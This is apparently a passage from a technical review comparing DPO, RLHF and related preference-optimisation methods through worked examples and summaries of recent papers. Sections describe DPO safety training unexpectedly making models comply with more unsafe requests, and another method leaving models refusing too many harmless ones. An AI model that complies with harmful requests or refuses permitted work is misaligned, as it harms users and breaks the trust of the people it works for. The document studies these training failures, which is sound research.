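$$\langle g_w,\ g_w - g_l\rangle = \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

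The preferred and rejected responses depend on the same weights, so making the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely if the two are similar. The preferred response loses probability whenever the inner product of the two gradients, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, is greater than ‖g_w‖². If the gradients were orthogonal, the inner product would be zero and the preferred response would always gain probability.

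A language model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding, and its inner product with the hidden embedding determines how probable the token is. Razin and colleagues show that when both responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Other tokens gain the most probability if their unembeddings point in that direction.

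Suppose these vectors have one component, running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, towards the affirmative. The score of "No" changes by −0.5 and that of "Never" by −0.75, so the gap between them widens, which lowers the loss. The score of "Yes" rises by 0.5.

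Something close to this happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained three models to prefer one single-token answer to another, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

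| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of preferred token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The last row shows a large but harmless displacement, since the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer. In the other rows, where the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the displaced probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. The experiment rules out several earlier explanations. With only one prompt and one token per response, the cause can't be conflict between training examples or the length of the responses, and an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for the task. The effect also appeared when the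 team skipped SFT. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred response never loses probability in a linear model with single-token responses and fixed embeddings, so training the hidden embeddings does matter.

For longer responses, they derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position in the preferred response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

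$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient expression above with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. To test this, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the falls. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, so the score partly reflects length.

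A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. In the first worked example of DPO, response B had a higher reward than A, but B's optimal probability was slightly below its reference probability because response C was better still. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement must often be harmless, since developers have trained many good assistants with DPO. Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, nearly any response that gains the probability it loses is wrong.

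### When training a model to refuse makes it comply

In safety training, Razin and colleagues could easily tell harmful displacement from harmless. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

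After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in order to favour another, much as in the example of "No" and "Never".

Lower probabilities for the refusals in the dataset can't explain such a drop by themselves. A 100-token refusal with a typical probability of 0.5 per token has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For the refusal rate to fall, training must also have lowered the probability of many similar responses, most of which were never in the data.

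This is also evidence that unsuitable data from other models is not the only cause of the problem, because the model being trained had written all the responses itself. The dataset was still fixed, so training did not adjust when the model began to comply. PPO would have sampled some of the harmful answers, and a reward model that favoured refusals would have given them low scores. That is a reason to expect PPO to do better, but the experiment did not include a PPO run.

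More recent results suggest that displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels. With Gemma-2, DPO markedly reduced the probability of the preferred responses. Yet across the models they tested, DPO was among the best methods at resisting harmful requests, though it gave lower-quality answers and refused too many harmless requests. Whether displacement leads to compliance or to over-refusal probably depends on how the preferred and rejected responses in each pair differ.

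### Can a different loss or dataset prevent it?

The simplest remedy is to leave out pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of their safety pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the scores for length, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the data is a major drawback, although pairs of two refusals contain little information about whether to refuse. They did not test whether the filter helps with general assistant training.

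DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), changes the loss instead. Razin and colleagues place it among the methods that add a term similar to SFT, so that training also rewards a high probability for the preferred response. When they added an SFT term to DPO in the safety experiment, refusal rates no longer dropped, though they rose less than with filtering. In the example with three responses, the label favours y₁ 80 per cent of the time and y₂ 20 per cent, so SFT on the preferred responses leads to (0.8, 0.2, 0), which also minimises the DPO loss. DPO alone does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. The added term helps by taking probability away from all of them, but that includes any good ones.

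Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, penalises any rise or fall from the reference probability, for both responses in a pair. In their tests this prevented the pronounced fall in the probability of preferred responses that they saw with DPO. But any term that covers only the responses in the dataset constrains other responses only indirectly. In the example, fixing the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ also fixes that of y₃. With real text, though, the compared responses hold almost none of the total probability, so the effect on all other responses again depends on how the network generalises.

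**Chi-squared preference optimisation.** Huang and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which they consider too weak in both DPO and RLHF. In their example, a prompt has four possible responses. The reference model gives a probability of 50 per cent to a safe answer with a reward of 0.5, 40 per cent to an answer with a reward of 0, and 5 per cent to each of two rare answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Ten preference pairs have about a 12 per cent chance of containing neither rare answer. The best-fitting reward model may then assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 94 per cent, and the policy's average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. Exact optimisation in RLHF against the same reward model would produce the same policy.

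Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself and not just with its logarithm. In practice, this means replacing log u in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(u) = u + \log u, \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and limiting how large the margin between two responses can count. If a response becomes nine times as probable as under the reference model, DPO's implicit reward for it rises by 2.2β, while χPO's rises by 10.2β. In the four-response example, χPO gives the overrated answer 26 per cent and the safe answer 72 per cent, for an average true reward of 0.36. This is insurance against a bad guess. Had the reward model guessed correctly, DPO would have earned 0.97 and χPO 0.62, so if both cases are equally likely, the methods earn almost the same on average.

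Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the preference data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They also prove that one form of DPO with an SFT term lacks this guarantee. The guarantee for χPO requires that the policy class contains the best policy and that differences in implicit reward stay within a known bound. Without the bound, χPO also doesn't determine the probability of y₃ in the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, because the policy (0.078, 0.022, 0.90) minimises its loss. The bound limits that probability. If no two responses may differ by more than 4 in implicit reward, y₃ can reach a probability of 0.71 under DPO but only about 0.28 under χPO.

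They then compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows the percentage that won, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

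χPO is far more robust to long training and to a low β. At each method's best setting, though, the difference is only 0.7 points, well within the error of the measurements. The same β also means a stronger total penalty in χPO, which stayed closer to the reference model. For a developer who can tune β and stop early, these results show little gain over DPO.

**Ensembles.** The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference pairs. Public datasets often break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method without this requirement, called PEPO. It works as follows:

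1. Split the preference pairs into separate subsets.
2. Train a policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss. Each policy consists of the same base model plus a small set of extra weights, which keeps the cost down.
3. Rescale the policies' probabilities so that they are comparable on the responses in the data.
4. Give each possible response the lowest of its rescaled probabilities, then normalise.

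A response can score highly only if all the policies favour it. Suppose two policies give y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90). After rescaling, they match on y₁ and y₂ and differ only on y₃. Taking the lower value for each response gives (0.72, 0.18, 0.10).

Step 4 would require a sum over all possible responses, so PEPO samples from the result indirectly. It draws a response from one policy and is less likely to accept it if another policy assigns it a lower probability. Generation slows down when the policies assign different probabilities. A version that needs less computation makes an approximate correction token by token.

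Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and also worked well with a 34-billion-parameter model. Their proof covers only the tabular case, with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate adjustable probability for each, so it doesn't cover how a neural network generalises from one response to another. All the policies in the ensemble start from the same base model, so they may all overrate the same kind of unseen response. If they do, even the lowest of their probabilities will be too high.

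## Why do two methods with the same ideal solution reach different results?

RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if their networks can represent the true reward and the best policy, and real networks may not be able to. If no setting of a model's weights matches the truth, the model is misspecified, and collecting more preference pairs won't fix that. Limited data can also make the two methods' results differ, because a reward function may take fewer examples to learn than the policy that maximises it.

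### When a network can't represent the ideal

Shi and colleagues compare the methods under misspecification. They assume that both have unlimited preference pairs from the reference model and optimise perfectly. They judge a policy by its value, which is the RLHF objective calculated with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
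| **Policy model can't** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either method can win |

If the policy model is too weak to represent the ideal policy but the reward model is strong enough, the reward model still learns the true reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy that the policy model can represent, so DPO can't beat it. DPO chooses from the same set of policies, but it picks the one whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, which may be a different policy.

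A small example shows how. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model. A and B have a true reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The ideal policy would split nearly all its probability between A and B. But this policy model has only one adjustable number, θ, which can range from −2 to 2, and it gives the three responses probabilities in the proportions

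$$\pi(A) : \pi(B) : \pi(C) = e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

Raising θ favours A at the expense of B, lowering it does the opposite, and C always lies between them.

RLHF sets θ to 2 (or to −2, which is equally good). At θ = 2, A has a probability of 87 per cent, C 12 per cent and B 2 per cent, and the value is 9.9. DPO leaves θ at 0, where C still has a probability of one third and the value is 8.0. Predicting that A beats C requires a positive θ, while predicting that B beats C requires a negative one. The two kinds of pair are equally common, so their effects cancel. RLHF only has to produce good responses, which it can do by making B unlikely, without getting both comparisons right.

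Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy and has them labelled, also ends at θ = 0. Shi and colleagues use a sampling scheme called PILAF, designed to bring online DPO's objective close to that of RLHF. If θ rises above 0, pairs of A and C become more common than pairs of B and C, which favours a further rise. But the other pairs, including those of A and B, where each wins half the time, push θ back towards 0 more strongly.

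The result reverses if the policy can be any distribution but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best-fitting reward model then gives A, B and C the same score, so RLHF keeps the policy the same as the reference model, while DPO finds the ideal policy, which has a value of 11.6.

When both models are too weak but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO reach the same result, because they fit the same function to the same data. Online DPO can then do better than either. If the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, RLHF and ordinary DPO give A a probability of 59 per cent, for a value of 15.6, while online DPO gives it 87 per cent, for a value of 20.3. Online DPO does better partly because it has extra information. It receives true preference labels for its new pairs, while RLHF fits its reward model only once.

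If one class of models can express more than the other, either method may do better, sometimes for odd reasons. In one constructed example, RLHF scores 0.73 to DPO's 0.67 using a reward model that wrongly ranks B below C.

Shi and colleagues also tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attributed to a particularly weak reward model.

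The experiments agree with the theory, but they use a small, old model, and in the strong-reward condition RLHF received the true reward instead of learning one from preferences. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win in the original DPO paper's film-review test to a weak reward model. A weak reward model can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also won there when PPO trained on the true scores.

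### When the mix of pairs changes the answer

In the first example, DPO leaves the policy the same as the reference model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls that example degenerate because its rewards are symmetric. The paper shows that DPO can also make a policy worse than the reference model, depending on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

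Their argument is geometric. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of prompt and response, so one can think of it as a point in a space with one dimension per combination. A policy has far fewer weights than this space has dimensions, so its implicit rewards cover only a thin surface within it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO projects the true reward onto this surface. In other words, it selects the implicit reward r that minimises

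$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\ \|\ p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here n is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses, p* is the true chance that the first beats the second, and p_r is the chance that r predicts. DPO finds the true reward if it lies on the surface and the data include enough different pairs. If the true reward lies off the surface, DPO must get some comparisons wrong, and the counts n determine which ones.

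Their example uses the same kind of one-number policy as before, but without the limits on θ. The true rewards are now 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The table shows the results with β = 1 and unlimited labels from the true preferences.

| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
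| DPO, almost all pairs compare A with C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the third row, DPO has correctly learned that A beats C. This policy can represent that only by raising θ, which makes B, the best response, the least likely. All the labels are correct, and the data differ from the second row's only in the mix of pairs. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, where the policy stays near the reference model and the surface is almost flat, but in this example it also holds at β = 1.

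RLHF with an accurate reward model can't produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference model. The reference model is always an available choice and its KL penalty is zero, so another policy can do better on RLHF's objective only if its average reward is higher. This guarantee depends on the reward model not being limited to the rewards the policy can represent. If it were, RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

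It is less clear how much this matters for a model with billions of weights. Such a model can usually fit the labels on tens of thousands of pairs, so it doesn't have to get one comparison wrong to get another right, as the toy policy does. The limits apply to the much larger set of responses that nobody has compared, where it's difficult to check what a better projection would have given.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds variables to the DPO loss so that the fitted reward can leave the surface. These variables can change the reward only in ways that wouldn't alter the RLHF policy, at least for small steps from the reference model. In the example, they can add a bonus shared equally by A and B, because θ can only raise the probability of one by lowering the other's. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and a shared bonus of (1.5, 1.5, 0),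 which the added variables can absorb. DPO's fit then no longer depends on the mix of pairs, and θ moves in the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues report that, in tests on real language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

### Why judging may be easier than writing

Misspecification favours RLHF only if it harms policies more than reward models. One reason to expect this is that the two networks have to learn different things.

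A reward model scores complete responses. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the right probability for a token depends on what is likely to follow it. In the ideal solution, the policy multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(q/β) and rescales. For the final token, q is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token y_t, it is

$$q(y_t) = \beta \log\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(q(s)/\beta\big)\big]$$

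where s is the next token, drawn from the reference model. So q combines the reward with the reference model's habits.

Suppose that β = 1 and a response has two tokens. If the first token is X, the reference model's response has a reward of 2 only 10 per cent of the time, and 0 otherwise. If the first token is Y, the reward is always 1. Then q is 0.49 for X and 1 for Y, so the optimal policy moves probability from X to Y, even though the best response begins with X. If the reference model completed X with the better ending half the time, q would be 1.43 for X, and the optimal policy would move probability from Y to X. In both cases, the reward model has to learn the same rewards of 2, 0 and 1 for the three responses.

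RLHF's policy must eventually learn these token values too, but it can learn them from as many of its own responses as the budget allows, whereas DPO can use only the labelled pairs.

Swamy and colleagues build their explanation on this difference, which they call a generation-verification gap. They compare it to a maze, where it is simple to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but solving the maze from any position requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. They suggest that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from limited data, even when they have the capacity for complex ones. The first stage of RLHF would then find a simple reward function, and the second would consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO would have to search among all policies. This is compatible with their proof that the methods are equivalent, because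 there they assume that both stages use the whole class of functions.

They tested the idea on Reddit summaries with the Pythia family of language models. To exclude differences between optimisers, they used the DPO loss throughout, so the experiments don't include PPO. Offline DPO trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the results. The online version won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same whatever fraction of the preference data they used.

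Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations:

- **Extra training examples might make optimisation easier.** They nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online version, with labels from the same reward model. The win rate barely changed.
- **A reward model might make better use of varied data.** They replaced the human pairs with a narrower set, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winner. A further round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
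- **The online version might keep the policy closer to the reference model.** Both versions used the same form of regularisation, yet the gap was still there.

They also compared an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and an intermediate scorer that added up token log-probabilities as DPO does but left out the reference model. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out human preferences, followed by the intermediate scorer and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when they used each to pick the best of many generated summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.

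If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When they limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. When they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training didn't help. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out. The offline policy still had room to improve, since a second epoch of offline DPO raised its score slightly.

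Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations would also predict them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the preference pairs cover them much better, and theories based on coverage also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human-written summary for a new prompt, so its scores may have been poor, and any method that relied on them would then have done badly. The constant gap across dataset sizes isn't decisive either, because the hypothesis predicts that the gap will close with enough data, and Swamy and colleagues have to assume that their largest dataset was still far too small.

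Shi and colleagues cite the test with the narrower data as evidence that online DPO can't improve much on DPO when the policy is misspecified, but Swamy and colleagues emphasise that a further online round did improve the policy.

### How many preference pairs does each method need?

Shi and colleagues make the idea of a simpler reward precise in a case where the reward model and the policy can both represent the truth and only the amount of data is limited. A response consists of two tokens, each described by d numerical features. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of these features, with k much smaller than d. The policy's target is dense because it also depends on how the reference model will continue, which can depend on all d features.

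Error here is the average squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps over the n pairs in the dataset. For DPO, no estimator can reduce this error below the order of d/n, where d is the number of features. Reward learning can reach about (k log d)/n if its estimator gives nonzero weight to at most k of the d features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constants.

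The proof of DPO's lower bound requires n to be at least on the order of d², or a million pairs in this example. The table shows the bounds at that size, again without constants.

| Method | Bound on the error | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, any estimator | at least d/n | 0.001 |
| Reward learning, at most k features allowed | at most k log d/n | 0.00007 |
| Reward learning, computationally efficient version | at most √(k log d/n) | 0.008 |

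The estimator in the second row is impractical because a brute-force search would have to compare about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. The efficient version penalises large weights, which drives most of them to zero, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's rate wherever the lower bound for DPO applies. It might do better in practice than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that a usable form of reward learning beats DPO.

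The construction is also special because the responses have only two tokens, the models are linear, and both methods receive the correct weights for the second token in advance. Ordinary reward-model training has no constraint that favours sparse solutions, so in this linear setting its error would also be of order d/n. RLHF in practice would therefore gain its advantage only if neural networks find sparse solutions without such a constraint.

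Real rewards may not be that sparse either. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of its features. With 1,000 features, k log d would be about 290 to 520, and the advantage would shrink from a factor of 14 to a factor of 2 to 3.5.

They also prove a gap in the value of the final policies, which matters more than the error in reward. The bounds on policy value separate the methods only over a limited range of dataset sizes. In the example with k = 10, this range is about one million to 14 million pairs, up to constants.

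An earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), reached a more mixed conclusion. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, that paper also assumes linear rewards, but judges policies by reward alone, without the KL penalty. Its bound on the statistical error is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. DPO's bound is smaller once n exceeds d/β², which is 100,000 pairs for d = 1,000 and β = 0.1. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF also has an additional error. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method is better, but they give no general reason to expect RLHF to need less data.

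Shi and colleagues' experiment supports their claim more directly than the theorem does. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO, and compared how well each learned the preferences. The ordinary reward model did better than DPO as the data became scarcer, both for general quality and for safety. This supports the view that explicit rewards take less data to learn, but it doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason.

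### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, blame the reference model for the gap. They claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for the optimal policy implies that

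$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The condition therefore fails if the reference model favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward gap cannot offset it. In that case, Yang and colleagues argue, RLHF produces a policy that still favours the rejected response, while DPO keeps increasing the preferred response's advantage relative to the reference model.

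That description of DPO fits only if the same response wins every time. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. But under the Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues also assume, labels vary. If y_w wins with probability p, and m is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the expected loss on the pair and its derivative are

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

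The loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, that is, when m equals the true reward gap. RLHF's optimal policy has the same margin, whichever response the reference model favours.

Suppose the reference model gives the better response a probability of 1 per cent and the worse one 20 per cent, β = 1, and people choose the better one 80 per cent of the time. RLHF's optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by four, from 1:20 to 1:5, so it still favours the worse response and violates the condition. DPO's expected loss at that policy is 0.500. Making the two responses equally likely would raise the loss to 0.648, so DPO also stops at 1:5.

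The claimed condition isn't necessary when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited and the policy can represent the optimum. It also doesn't explain what happens when the same response in a pair is always preferred. DPO would then push the margin between the two responses towards infinity whether the reference model is good or bad, and its result would differ from that of RLHF with any finite reward.

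Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's updates become too weak to correct a bad reference model. But the sigmoid that weights each pair starts at 0.5 however bad the reference model is. Although the weight falls as the margin grows, the updates should balance out at the true reward gap if the labels vary.

The condition can also easily fail for reasons unrelated to quality. If β = 0.1 and people prefer one response to another 80 per cent of the time, the condition fails once the preferred response is about a million times less probable than the other under the reference model. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each reduce a response's probability by that much, so a better but slightly longer answer could violate the condition.

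Both methods can still leave a policy that favours the worse response, which is a practical concern. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds constraints to the RLHF objective so that the preferred response ends up more probable. They report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. But the constraints change the goal that RLHF and DPO share, so better results wouldn't show that the two had different goals to begin with.

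One criticism of DPO applies equally to RLHF's exact solution for the same reward, so it can't explain why the two methods reach different results. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and similar losses can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal, meaning that its probabilities match human preferences. For example, if people prefer one of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and the reference model already gives that answer 80 per cent of the time, DPO with β = 1 raises the figure to 94 per cent, as does RLHF's exact solution. The paper proposes new losses that avoid this by abandoning the implicit reward.

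## What happens when the preference data do not resemble the model's own responses?

Developers often train on preference pairs that someone else collected, so the responses come from other models. This is a form of distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions it meets. Such shift can arise at three points. Before DPO begins, the SFT data may differ from the responses in the preference pairs. During training, the policy changes while the pairs stay the same. After release, users may send prompts unlike any in the training data. More SFT can bring the starting model closer to the pairs, but it can't stop the policy from drifting away from them during training or prepare it for every prompt.

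### When the starting model writes differently

The initial DPO loss doesn't show whether the preference data resemble the model's own responses, because it is 0.693 for every pair. Suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰. With β = 0.1, DPO can reduce the loss to 0.313 by making the preferred response about 150 times as likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. The model will still almost never write either, so any change in what it does write has to come from how the network generalises.

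Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, to test how the starting model affects DPO and PPO. They treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their first starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For the second, they continued SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, which brought the model closer to the preference data. They then ran DPO and PPO from each starting model, which also served as the reference model.

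The dataset's creators supplied the models that scored the results. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model the creators had released, and a lower harm score is better.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Harm score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | None | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| SFT on Alpaca | DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| Further SFT on safe responses | DPO | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
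| SFT on Alpaca | PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| Further SFT on safe responses | PPO | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

DPO made the Alpaca model's responses somewhat safer but less helpful. Further supervised fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points but hardly changed PPO's. Xu and colleagues conclude that distribution shift affects DPO more than PPO.

The safety rate exaggerates the contrast between DPO and PPO, since PPO had almost no room to improve on 99.5 per cent. The harm score, which has no such ceiling, also supports their conclusion, improving by 2.53 for DPO and 0.25 for PPO. Helpfulness does not support it, because it rose by 2.57 for DPO and 2.78 for PPO, so on this measure PPO benefited from the better starting model at least as much as DPO did.

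The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because SFT on safe responses both makes the preference data more familiar and teaches the model to answer safely. Elsewhere, the paper lists a Llama 2 SFT model that gave safe responses 52.1 per cent of the time. If that is the model with the further SFT, 10.5 of the 16.4 points were there before DPO began. DPO would then have added 13.8 points to the Alpaca model and 19.7 to the other, so familiarity with the data may have helped, but by less than 16.4 points. A cleaner test would run the further SFT on equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, which would teach the style of the data without favouring safety.

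The starting model was only one of the problems with DPO on this dataset. Removing some of the pairs raised DPO's safety rate further, as the next section explains.

### A pretrained model as the reference

The same team ran a more extreme test on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, either straight from pretraining or after SFT that brought it closer to the APPS data. They measured pass@5, the share of problems solved by at least one of five generated programs.

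| Starting and reference model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 8.5% | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.7% | 12.8% | 15.1% |

The paper gives scores before preference training for each difficulty level, but no overall average. The averages here give the middle level three times the weight of either the easy or the hard level, which reproduces the paper's overall figure for PPO. The pretrained model scored 8.5 per cent with worked examples in its prompt, and might have scored lower without them.

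DPO did not improve the SFT model, and it destroyed nearly all of the pretrained model's ability. PPO improved both models, especially the weaker pretrained one. Replacing the SFT model with the pretrained model as the reference lowered DPO's score by 12.6 points and PPO's by only 1.3. Since this change was the same for both methods, the general benefit of SFT can't explain the difference.

The feature that protected PPO is harder to identify. Its reward came from the tests, at 10 points for a program that passed them all and 0 otherwise, so this wasn't RLHF with a learned reward model. PPO could generate new programs, and each was scored correctly. It also trained for 16 epochs, and the team kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. DPO trained for one epoch because it was already making the model worse. The result shows that DPO can fail badly when its reference model's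 outputs differ greatly from the preference data, but PPO might have done less well with a reward model that made mistakes.

### A narrower dataset

A preference dataset may also omit whole areas in which the model will have to respond, as in Xu and colleagues' test, mentioned earlier, with the "helpful-base" subset of HH-RLHF. With the subset, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO 0.544. With the full dataset, PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.615 in this comparison, and the SFT model scored 0.532.

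When trained on the subset, DPO was barely better than the SFT model. It kept about 14 per cent of the improvement it had achieved with the full data, while PPO kept about 38 per cent of its own. But PPO lost more in absolute terms, 0.116 against DPO's 0.071. PPO learns its reward from the same pairs, so narrow data harm it too.

The subset has fewer pairs and a narrower range than the full dataset, and either difference could explain the lower scores. Comparing it with a random sample of the same size would have separated the two effects.

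### Why DPO needs wider coverage than RLHF

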